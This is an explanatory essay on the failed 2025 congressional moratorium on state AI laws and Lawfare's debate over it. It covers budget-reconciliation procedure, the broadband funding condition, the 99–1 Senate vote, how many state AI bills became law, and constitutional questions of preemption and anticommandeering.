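# Lawfare on the failed 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

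## What the moratorium said and why the Senate removed it

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a large budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. One provision, the AI moratorium, would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at artificial intelligence. Senators rewrote it several times in June, then removed it by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July. President Trump signed the bill without it on 4 July. That left nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more pending, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

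Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security produced by the Lawfare Institute with the Brookings Institution, covered the provision from before the House vote until well after its defeat. Some of its writers took part in the debate. On 9 May, Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, urged Congress to override state AI laws. Kevin Frazier is a senior editor at Lawfare and a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas. Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, and the news agency AP credits him with first proposing an AI moratorium, in 2024. Ten days later, Hester and Marcus (2025), in *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees*, argued the opposite. Katie Fry Hester is a Democratic state senator in Maryland, and Gary Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University.

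Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and Lawfare's research director at the time, had called for preemption in Lawfare in 2024 with Dean Ball. In late May, Rozenshtein discussed the House provision with Frazier on the Lawfare podcast *Rational Security* (Anderson, Rozenshtein and Frazier, 2025). The episode's page now lists Rozenshtein as a member of staff at Anthropic, an AI company with an interest in who regulates AI. In June 2025, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, and a colleague, Mackenzie Arnold, critiqued the Senate's drafts in detail almost as soon as they appeared. Bullock later wrote two Lawfare articles on how preemption should work, *AI Federalism* (2025) and *Congress Should Do Something* (2026).

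### Preemption and the budget process

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Congress can leave courts to infer preemption, or it can specify in a statute which state laws are overridden, which is called express preemption. Bullock gives the example of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which expressly preempted state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services".

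Frazier and Thierer proposed that Congress either expressly preempt state law in favor of a uniform national standard for AI or, if a standard proved too hard to pass, adopt a "learning period moratorium", a time-limited pause on new AI rules while legislators studied the technology. The House provision resembled the moratorium because it set no federal standard, but it would also have blocked enforcement of AI laws that states had already passed. The National Retail Federation, which supported the provision, read it the same way, referring to "both future and existing" state laws in its statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*.

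The moratorium was in a tax and spending bill because that bill could pass through budget reconciliation, a special procedure for budget measures that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. An ordinary bill needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. The Senate passed this bill 51–50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog.

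The Byrd rule was an obstacle to the moratorium because it restricts what reconciliation bills can include. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, the rule bars provisions that do not affect the budget and those whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to their policy purpose. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions comply. An order to states to stop enforcing their AI laws, with no funding attached, neither spends nor raises federal money. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who wanted one national rule for AI, was already unsure in mid-May whether the provision would survive Senate procedure, according to an AP report in Fortune (2025).

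### From the House text to the five-year compromise

The first text, from the House Energy and Commerce Committee, barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". Before the floor vote, the drafters narrowed the ban to laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and would help preserve enforcement against child sexual abuse material. That explains the criminal exemption, but the interstate-commerce phrase looks more like an answer to constitutional doubts, since Congress would have relied on its power to regulate commerce among the states.

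The criminal exemption did not protect the civil laws that many states use to regulate AI. A Senate Commerce Committee document lists examples that the House text would have blocked. A 2023 Washington State law lets candidates sue the sponsor of content that alters their speech or appearance with AI if the content carries no disclosure. Montana gives candidates and parties a similar right in the 60 days before an election. Neither law imposes criminal penalties.

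The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. The Rules Committee had rejected an attempt by Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, to strike the moratorium, so the House never voted on the provision separately. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later wrote, "I would have voted NO if I had known this was in there", IAPP reported.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, was in charge of the provision in the Senate. His draft of 5 June dealt with the Byrd rule by making the moratorium, on paper, a condition on a grant. According to Roll Call (2025), the draft added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which gives states federal grants to build internet connections, and made eligibility depend on pausing state and local AI regulation.

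The International Center for Law & Economics thought "ill-conceived" state AI laws deserved a pause, but warned in *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium* that linking the pause to broadband money, which states had already worked to obtain, would set a bad precedent.

On 25 June Cruz's committee released a revision that renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and stressed that states could avoid it by declining the new $500 million. The change was aimed at the parliamentarian and at Republicans who objected to the federal government dictating to states, but it started a dispute over which funds the condition covered. BEAD already held $42.45 billion, about 85 times the new sum, and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said the text put all of it at risk. Cruz's office answered, in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium,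 Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025), that the government had already committed the older funds to states and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed the condition applied only to the new money.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, found that Cruz was only partly right about the draft. The subsection that set the new condition did apply only to money made available after enactment. But a separate amendment, to the program's rules on withdrawing grants, had no such limit. It let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds awarded to" any state that broke the moratorium's terms, whatever year the funds came from. A state that accepted any of the $500 million, and later enforced a law that turned out to violate the pause, could therefore lose its entire broadband allocation. Refusing the new money reduced the risk but did not remove it, because if the department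 withdrew a state's old grant for an unrelated reason, such as poor performance, any new award of the same money would carry the AI condition.

Cantwell went further, arguing in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that every state would have to certify compliance whether or not it wanted the new funds, because no state had yet passed its money on to the companies that would build the networks. On her reading, Utah, which requires businesses to disclose when a customer is dealing with generative AI, would have had $317 million frozen. The Institute for Law & AI's narrower reading seems better supported. Even on that reading, the provision was a problem for a governor with rural broadband to build. It did not help that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI", which an optional grant program does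 not do.

Bullock and Arnold found a second fault, which drew less public attention. The draft said without qualification that no participating state "may enforce" AI laws, and it did not limit the penalty to the loss of grant money. Courts have read similar words in the Airline Deregulation Act as letting private companies sue to block a preempted state law. An AI company could therefore have asked a federal court for a ruling before a state acted, or raised the moratorium as a defense afterwards. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock 2025), a memo of 26 June, explains that this also created a procedural problem, because the moratorium could stay in the bill only if it was a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending. A state's promise not to enforce its AI laws can be a term of a grant, but a lawsuit by a company that is not a party to the grant cannot.

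A short amendment could have fixed both faults by ruling out private suits and protecting the old broadband money. The only penalty left would then have been the loss of a share of $500 million, which a large state determined to regulate AI could have done without. Changes that brought the text closer to satisfying the Byrd rule also made it less useful to the companies that wanted relief from state law.

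The parliamentarian cleared an early version, then, according to the Center for American Progress, advised Cruz to rewrite the pause, and later cleared it again. "The issue is settled," Cruz said. The procedural question was settled, but the votes still depended on Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had objected since May that the moratorium would undo her state's protections. Tennessee's ELVIS Act shields performers' voices and likenesses from unauthorized AI imitation.

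On 29 June Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a new text that cut the pause from ten years to five. It let states keep enforcing "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that cover AI only in the way they cover other technologies, and listed as examples laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and a person's name, image, voice and likeness. Earlier drafts had exempted generally applicable laws outright, but the new one exempted them only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

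That evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out in *The AI Moratorium* that the ELVIS Act would likely fail the burden test that Blackburn had negotiated to protect it, because the act is aimed almost entirely at AI and AI companies would bear nearly all of its burden. The test could be read as applying only to the last item in the list, the common law, but a comma before the test's wording suggests that it applies to every item. Arnold and Bullock allowed that a court might disagree, and thought litigation was close to certain either way. The compromise might also have been broader than the earlier drafts, because the test could catch laws they left alone, such as general rules on facial recognition or data protection.

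The R Street Institute still thought the compromise worth having. In *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, it called the language reasonable but conceded that legislative drafting is "open to considerable interpretation" and that each specific exemption invites demands for another. Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than 24 hours after striking it.

### Who was for it and who was against

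At first, the moratorium's supporters were more powerful than its opponents. Republican leaders in both chambers and the White House backed it, and the president's AI adviser David Sacks and Lutnick promoted it in public. Cruz's committee collected endorsements from the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the Consumer Technology Association, the Club for Growth and the American Innovators Network, a startup lobby. They all argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies down, especially small ones, and give China an advantage.

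Hester and Marcus cite a Politico report that OpenAI, Meta, Google and IBM, along with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, were urging Washington to adopt national rules that would rein in state laws. Wanting such rules is compatible with supporting the moratorium but not quite the same, since the moratorium contained none. AP also counted some tech companies among the moratorium's opponents.

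The opposing side was larger and much more varied. According to Inside Privacy, it included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and state legislators from all 50 states. MeriTalk reported that more than 260 state lawmakers signed a single letter. Axios (2025) reported that over 100 groups speaking for consumers and children had called on Congress to drop the provision, alongside labor unions and faith organizations. The critics in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* include Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and a highway safety group worried about self-driving cars.

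The bill needed only Republican votes, so Democrats alone could not have stopped it, and conservative opposition mattered most. The Heritage Foundation opposed the moratorium. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Steve Bannon's show to denounce an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists" and asked viewers to call their senators. Davis told AP that he had also texted Trump directly, advising him to stay neutral despite pressure from Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz. Many of these conservatives still resented how social media companies had handled speech during the pandemic and around elections, and saw no reason to trust the same industry with AI. Others cared mainly about states' rights. Thierer, who came up with the idea of the moratorium, told AP that "animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans was "the differentiating factor".

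Axios judged that the broadband condition "backfired." It was meant to get the moratorium past the parliamentarian, but it let all of these groups campaign on the concrete warning that states could lose $42 billion.

### How a close fight became 99–1

Four days before the vote, The Texas Tribune (2025) named four Republican senators as the most ardent opponents: Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. If every Democrat voted to strike the provision, these four would bring the total to 51. Without Blackburn, the total would be 50, and a Senate amendment fails on a tie. This is presumably why Cruz was willing to rewrite the text around her concerns, and why her withdrawal was so damaging.

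Blackburn withdrew during the "vote-a-rama", a session of more than a day in which senators vote on one amendment after another. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) prints in full her statement, in which she warned that the language "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She then joined Cantwell, Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, in backing an amendment to delete the whole section.

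By then the moratorium's supporters had little to gain from a recorded vote. They would probably lose, and each of them would be on record against 17 Republican governors and a long list of children's groups. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes Cruz acknowledging that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter". Cruz blamed "outside interests" for the collapse of a deal that he said Trump had called "terrific", then urged the Senate to remove the provision and voted to do so. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, was the only senator to vote against removal.

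The Senate vote count is a poor measure of opposition to preemption. The provision's own sponsor voted to remove it, and most of the Republicans who did so had not been leading any fight against it a few days earlier. Some who voted for removal wanted a different kind of preemption. Blackburn said the states should not be blocked "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy, and Cantwell said the vote made room for a new federal framework. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for preemption, and Congress was trying again by November. The 215–214 House vote is no better a measure of support, since members were voting on taxes and spending. The events of June are better evidence that the moratorium was in trouble on its merits, because each concession to one group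 of critics gave another group something new to attack.

Lawfare released a post-mortem the day after the vote, as the first episode of a podcast it makes with the University of Texas School of Law. In *Scaling Laws*, Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2025) discussed the procedural hurdles, the confusing drafting, the maneuvering before the vote and the Republican party's fragmentation on technology policy. The guests were Thierer and Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The panel was not neutral, since both hosts and Thierer had argued for preemption in Lawfare articles that are on the Scaling Laws page's reading list.

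The episode also discussed whether Congress has failed to pass AI laws because it is broken or because it chose not to act. People on both sides of the moratorium had already answered this. Blackburn said on the Senate floor that "this body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology", and listed bills on privacy and on AI imitations of artists that Congress had not passed while states passed their own. Frazier and Thierer had written in May that the Constitution's framers meant Congress to take the lead on interstate commerce, "even if that meant delaying substantive action". Blackburn sees the states as filling a gap that a moratorium without a federal law would reopen. Frazier and Thierer treat federal delay as a legitimate policy in itself, which state laws would defeat.

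## The policy dispute over pausing state AI laws

Frazier and Thierer could accept a slow Congress because they expected the states to do more harm in the meantime. By 9 May 2025, when their article appeared, legislators had introduced 1,000 AI bills in just over four months, the vast majority of them in the states. Frazier and Thierer praised bills to study how governments use AI, a Montana law protecting public access to computing power, and a Utah program that relaxes some rules for companies while they develop safeguards with the state. But they objected to safety rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and to rules against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by automated systems in decisions such as hiring.

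### The case for one national policy

Frazier and Thierer first objected that these bills would create legal confusion. The bills defined even "artificial intelligence" differently and relied on open-ended phrases such as "reasonable care" and "consequential decisions". A company operating nationwide would have to work out what each phrase meant in each state. Large companies could handle this more easily than startups, and open-source developers, who release their models for anyone to use, typically had the fewest resources for it. Frazier and Thierer also argued that AI is interstate commerce and therefore a matter for Congress, and that burdensome state laws would cause American industry to lose ground to China.

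Frazier and Thierer's evidence on costs was mostly testimony. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told senators that week that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". A venture capital firm warned that a patchwork would "cripple Little Tech". Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, a Democrat, had raised the same concern when he signed his state's AI law in 2024. All three sources were informed, but Altman and the venture capital firm had money at stake, and Frazier and Thierer did not estimate compliance costs.

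Frazier and Thierer proposed two remedies, express preemption with few exceptions and a learning-period moratorium, and preferred the first. Thierer had ranked them the same way a month earlier in a filing to a House working group. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) wrote that Congress would "optimally" begin with comprehensive preemption, but he doubted that it could agree on what a federal framework should contain.

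Only express preemption would have come with a federal standard, but Frazier and Thierer cared less about that standard than their ranking suggests. They acknowledged that Congress might eventually add "light-touch" rules, such as minimum transparency standards for some frontier systems, but called such details "secondary" to taking regulatory power from state and local governments.

### Two proposals from 2024

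Thierer's original moratorium proposal, which the R Street Institute published in May 2024, would have restrained the federal government as well as the states. It would have blocked any new general-purpose AI regulator, new licensing schemes, open-ended liability for algorithms, and confusing state and local rules. Thierer also expected a federal preemption standard to leave education, insurance and law enforcement partly to the states.

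The House provision kept only the limits on states. Frazier and Thierer (2025) pointed out in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide to the House text, that federal agencies could still issue AI rules during the ten years. A pause that binds only the states is harder to defend as a period of study than one that binds every level of government, because it also shifts power to the federal government, regardless of how that power is used.

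In June 2024, Lawfare published *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (Ball and Rozenshtein 2024), a response to California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to give assurances under oath that their models could not cause mass casualties or $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed it. Ball and Rozenshtein distinguished among rules on AI models, rules on particular uses of AI, and laws on conduct that apply whatever technology a person uses. They wanted Congress to preempt mainly the rules on models and leave states free to set their own rules on matters such as AI in job searches or customer service.

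Ball and Rozenshtein suggested three ways to write such a law. Congress could stop states from hindering the distribution of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It could reserve technical standards to federal agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Or it could limit the states' power to make developers liable for what users do, presuming that users are responsible unless evidence shows otherwise. They admitted that any of these would also preempt some state rules on use, because the categories overlap.

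They worried about a patchwork of state laws and about whether a state could hire the experts it would need, but the problem they considered "most fundamental" was representation. Most leading AI companies are in California, so California could decide how much risk the whole country should accept, although most Americans can't vote there. This objection is nearly the opposite of the patchwork complaint, since one dominant state would produce a uniform rule. The objection would apply even if only one state ever passed a law.

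A commentator for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) saw a pattern in arguments of this kind, in which writers agree that AI could cause large disasters and that targeted rules are needed, then oppose each actual bill aimed at the danger. The commentator's examples included Ball and Rozenshtein's article, which the commentary describes as a call to preempt "all state-level AI regulation". That is an overstatement, since the article left most rules on AI use alone and did not necessarily oppose federal rules on models. But the complaint has some merit if no federal rules are coming.

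### The state legislators' reply

Hester and Marcus argued that the House provision would have blocked state AI laws without replacing them with a federal standard, and that the states were "the only actors currently positioned to lead". They listed protections that would be blocked, including election deepfake laws in 20 states and Colorado's law on AI in important decisions about consumers and employees. They also cited a poll in which 82 percent of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI. The poll is good evidence that voters wanted regulation, but it does not show that they wanted it from the states.

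The Lawfare article was adapted from an open letter signed by seven other state legislators from Colorado, Connecticut, Minnesota, New York, Virginia and Vermont. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, the full letter by Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, replies directly to Frazier and Thierer in a passage that the Lawfare version omits.

The letter's signatories predicted that neither the United States nor China would win the competition over AI, because companies in both countries were building similar models with similar techniques and data. Any lead would be small and short. They also argued that regulation would be a "trivial" cost for trillion-dollar companies, and that China had caught up despite having more national AI regulation than the United States. These arguments answer the claim about national competition better than the claim about startups. The cost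 may not be trivial for a company with ten employees, and the letter has no estimate of that cost either.

Gonzalez and colleagues also accused Frazier and Thierer of presenting a "false choice" between a coherent federal law and a state patchwork. They argued that the real alternative to state law was "essentially zero enduring federal AI law", because executive orders change from one president to the next. This criticism fits the moratorium well but express preemption less so, unless one assumes, as they did, that Congress was unlikely to pass a serious standard. Finally, they objected that Frazier and Thierer had ignored states' rights, which is partly a constitutional question.

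In their June guide, Frazier and Thierer denied that the moratorium would leave people unprotected. Consumer protection, civil rights and product liability laws would still apply to AI, and states could pass new laws that did not single it out. They were right that the critics had exaggerated in places. Hester and Marcus had written that the provision would undo "literally every bit" of state privacy legislation, but general privacy laws would probably have lost only their AI-specific parts.

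The guide's advice to states, though, shows how hard the line would have been to follow. It suggested that a state worried about AI bias in lending could strengthen its discrimination rules for "all automated decision-making systems" used in lending. But the House text covered automated decision systems as well as AI, and defined them to include processes derived from statistical modeling and data analytics. The moratorium might therefore have also blocked a law aimed only at automated lending. A law against all discriminatory lending, automated or not, would have been safer.

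State legislators evidently did not think existing law was enough. Just Security, a law and policy publication, cites nearly 100 measures across 38 states. That count is evidence of what legislators believed, but it doesn't prove they were right. On deepfakes, at least, the two sides held similar views, since Frazier and Thierer had themselves written in May that public unease about convincing fakes deserved attention.

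### How many of the bills became law

Most of the 1,000 bills did not become law. In *2025 State of State AI Policy*, MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, counted 1,208 state AI bills by the end of 2025. Of these, 144 (12 percent) became law. Only 28 of the new laws put specific duties on private companies that develop or deploy AI, which is about a fifth of the laws and 2 percent of the bills. Another 67 dealt with deepfakes, 22 applied only to government use of AI, and 27 imposed no duties.

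An even smaller share of the laws put duties on AI developers. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) classed ten of the 136 laws enacted by 21 November, about 7 percent, as mandates on developers. Five came from California, and the other five from Illinois, Nevada, New York, Oregon and Texas. Six of the ten were narrow, mostly concerning companion chatbots or software that poses as a health professional. The Oregon law only bars anything that is not human from using nursing titles. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor had not yet signed, brought the year's total to at least 11.

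The prediction about discrimination laws proved even less accurate. Frazier and Thierer had warned that dozens of states were considering them, but no state enacted a law like Colorado's in 2025. Virginia came closest, but its governor vetoed the bill. They had also mentioned in passing that a working group of lawmakers from more than 45 states was trying to make these bills uniform, which seems at odds with their argument about a patchwork of state laws.

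Other trackers define AI bills differently. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) considered only bills that could affect private AI development or deployment. It found 210, of which 20 had passed. MultiState's much wider definition includes bills on study committees and self-driving cars, as well as "right to compute" bills like the Montana law that Frazier and Thierer admired, so its total is a poor guide to the burden on companies.

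These results were not available in May 2025, and even if few bills pass, those that do can still be harmful. Companies also have to track pending bills, and one law in a large state can affect products everywhere. Still, the frontier safety laws that did pass are more alike than those who warned of a patchwork implied. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, found that California, New York and Illinois had all built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It called mandated transparency "the right starting point". The details differ, but a company can meet every state's deadline for reporting an incident by meeting the shortest one.

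### Three state laws and two kinds of preemption

How much the moratorium would have restricted the states depends on which laws it covered. *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (Frazier, 2025), published that September after the moratorium's defeat, proposed a narrower law, the UNITE-AI Act. The draft act would bar states for three years from regulating how companies design, train and distribute AI models, unless a state obtained a waiver. States could still regulate how people use AI within their borders. This distinction is close to the one Ball and Rozenshtein drew in 2024, and it would leave in place many state laws that the House text would have blocked.

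Frazier and Thierer opened their case with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. They described annual third-party inspections and imagined AI companies searching for different auditors in different states. But Phillips-Robins and Singer point out in *The State of State AI Law* (2025) that the bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required no audits. It did contain a more intrusive rule, a ban on deploying large developers' models that created an "unreasonable" risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

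Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes the final statute, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework, so the heaviest duties do not fall on startups. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

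Ball and Rozenshtein's doubts about state expertise look more reasonable here. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that the new state office overseeing the law made its first full-time hire only in September 2026. In November the state attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law.

The House text would have blocked the RAISE Act because it imposes documentation duties specifically on AI. Frazier's draft, which preempts state safety requirements for developing advanced models, would probably have blocked it too. Frazier (2025) argued for federal control in testimony to a House subcommittee, *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, on the grounds that AI companies cannot afford 50 separate training runs, so one state's training rules change the model that everyone gets. That argument applies poorly to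 the final act, because a company can publish a safety framework and report an accident to New York without retraining anything.

Colorado's 2024 law, SB24-205, required developers of high-risk AI systems and deployers (organizations that use them, such as employers) to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It never took effect in that form. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB26-189. One of the replacement's sponsors was Robert Rodriguez, who had signed the open letter against the moratorium. *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, an analysis by the law firm Constangy, describes the new law as substantially narrower, with a focus on notice, transparency, recordkeeping and human review. The new law applies to decisions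 made from 1 January 2027.

Both Colorado laws would almost certainly have been unenforceable under the House text. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* counted comprehensive laws like SB24-205 and rules giving people a human review of automated decisions as unenforceable. Frazier's draft would have blocked only part of the original act. It protects state laws against unlawful discrimination in the use of AI, so the duties on employers and other deployers could stand, but duties that forced developers to change a model sold nationwide could not. Most of the replacement law would probably survive under the draft.

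Colorado's experience supports both sides. The state found the faults in its own law and corrected them before the duties began, which is how state experimentation should work. But businesses spent two years preparing for rules that kept changing, and in October 2026 the rules for the new law were still in draft, less than three months before they were due to apply. Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. Both sides had also lacked such an estimate in May 2025.

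Many state laws on election deepfakes, including Washington's and Montana's, require the people who make or sponsor the material to include a disclaimer. State election deepfake laws have little to do with how developers build AI models. Many states passed theirs before the 2024 election, according to MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025). Because the moratorium failed, these laws are still up to the states and the courts.

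MultiState thought the House text would probably block the disclaimer laws, but was less certain about them than about Colorado's. The text did not define "regulating", so a state could have argued that it was regulating campaign advertisers, not AI systems. An exemption added before the House vote would have preserved laws with criminal penalties. Four months later, a draft by Frazier, one of the House text's best-known defenders, removed most of the doubt by explicitly allowing states to require disclosure of deepfakes in political ads.

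### The precedents for a learning period

Supporters could point to two earlier federal moratoriums. One, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, stopped state and local governments from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce and from taxing internet access. Its focus on discriminatory taxes resembles the House text's exemption for laws that treat AI like other technology. But the Act covered only a narrow class of taxes, and states could still pass laws to fight online fraud or protect children online. The House provision would have covered AI-specific rules on safety, discrimination and consumer disclosure.

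The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 is a weaker precedent for the House text because it restrained federal agencies, not states. It kept regulators from imposing rules too early on companies that fly people into space. The act is a fair model for Thierer's 2024 proposal, which would also have limited new federal rules, but the House provision had dropped that part.

Congress made the internet tax ban permanent in 2016, and the spaceflight moratorium runs until 2028, 24 years after Congress enacted it. These are only two cases, but they give some support to critics who doubted that a temporary pause on state AI laws would end on time.

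Frazier and Thierer also cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which bars state rules that prevent companies from offering telecommunications services. They grouped it with the internet tax law as cases where Congress overrode the states without creating a new regulatory regime. But telecommunications already had a federal regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, and Thierer complained in his 2024 article that it was still regulating too much. Their examples from banking and medical devices also involve federal standards or supervision. These are better precedents for the remedy Frazier and Thierer preferred, preemption with a national standard, than for the moratorium the House passed.

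## Whether Congress could lawfully stop states from regulating AI

The two Lawfare articles of May 2025 made their constitutional claims in a few lines each. Hester and Marcus called the House provision "likely at odds with the 10th Amendment", which reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. They predicted "years of lawsuits" and expected defenders to reply that AI is part of interstate commerce, which Congress can regulate under the Commerce Clause, but they did not explain why that power would not cover the provision. Frazier and Thierer relied on the Commerce Clause without explaining why a power to regulate commerce includes a power to stop states from regulating it.

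### The commerce power and the Tenth Amendment

The Tenth Amendment covers only powers that Congress lacks, so the broad form of Hester and Marcus's objection fails if the commerce power extends to AI. That power almost certainly extends to frontier models, since companies sell access to them nationwide. Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025) accepts that Congress "clearly has the power to regulate AI", though it considers the moratorium likely unconstitutional on other grounds.

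Congress's power over local uses of AI is less obvious. In *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*, Goodman (2025), a law professor at Rutgers, imagines Tennessee regulating educational software that a Tennessee company makes for Tennessee schools, and finds it hard to see anything interstate in that. But the Supreme Court lets Congress regulate local activity that, added up across the country, substantially affects an interstate market. In Gonzales v. Raich (2005), it applied the federal marijuana ban to patients who grew the drug at home for their own use. Selling software to schools is more commercial than growing marijuana for personal use. The final House text also covered only AI systems "entered into interstate commerce", so a purely local product might have fallen outside the moratorium anyway.

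Goodman's other example is a Texas bill requiring state agencies to disclose when they use AI to deal with the public. This example is harder to answer, but mainly because the bill regulates only the state's own government, which raises a question about the anticommandeering doctrine, discussed below, more than about the commerce power.

*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026), a Georgetown law journal article, makes a more careful Tenth Amendment argument. Consumer protection, education and public health are traditional state responsibilities, and courts presume that Congress does not mean to displace state law in such areas unless it makes that clear. Hung treats the House provision as field preemption, in which courts infer from thorough federal regulation that Congress wanted no state law on the subject. Because the federal government hardly regulated AI, Hung expected courts to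 be skeptical.

But courts need to infer what Congress wanted only when Congress has not stated it, and the House text stated that "no State" could enforce AI laws. Hung also faults the provision for leaving AI undefined, but Goodman quotes definitions from it. The presumption would have mattered more in borderline cases, such as whether a disclaimer rule for election ads "regulates" AI.

### Whether the ban commandeered the states

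A narrower objection based on the Tenth Amendment is more serious. Under the anticommandeering doctrine, Congress may not order states to pass laws or forbid them from doing so. In Murphy v. NCAA (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal provision that barred states from authorizing sports betting. The Court held that a valid preemption provision must exercise a power that the Constitution gives Congress. It must also be best read as regulating private actors, not states, either by restricting what private actors do or by giving them rights. The betting provision only required states to keep their own prohibitions. It did not itself prohibit anyone from betting or give bookmakers a right to take bets.

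The House text was also worded as an order to states. In *Moratoria After Murphy*, Riggs, then a third-year student at Yale Law School, argues that this wording does not settle whether the moratorium was lawful. Riggs points out that the Airline Deregulation Act is worded the same way, and that the Court in *Murphy* approved of that act because it gives airlines a federal right. On Riggs's account, an AI moratorium would give companies and individuals a right not to be subject to state AI laws.

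That right would not have to protect any particular conduct. An airline may set its own fares, but it could still break a state's discrimination law by charging different fares by race. Riggs compares this with the constitutional protection of religion. A Catholic who speeds to get to Mass can be fined like anyone else, but a state may not single out religion for restrictions.

Just Security rejects the comparison with airlines because the airline law was part of a comprehensive federal scheme, while no federal framework governs private AI development. It also argues that a benefit to companies is not enough when Congress restrains a state. The federal right must be "more than an incidental consequence" of that restraint, or the distinction between preemption and commandeering would disappear.

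Riggs argues that Congress can preempt state laws without creating a federal regulatory scheme. The Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause for lack of such a scheme. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 set up no regulatory apparatus when it gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts. Courts also strike down some state laws that burden interstate commerce even when Congress has passed no law on the subject, as the Supreme Court did with an Illinois rule on truck mudflaps. In Riggs's view, Congress should be able to do the same by statute.

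Riggs's best argument is that a law commanding the states would be unconstitutional even if it were part of a federal regulatory scheme. Congress regulated gun sales extensively, but in Printz v. United States (1997) the Court still struck down its order that local officers run background checks on buyers. If federal rules did not make that order valid preemption, it is hard to see why a law preempting state regulation would become an unconstitutional command just because Congress enacted no rules of its own.

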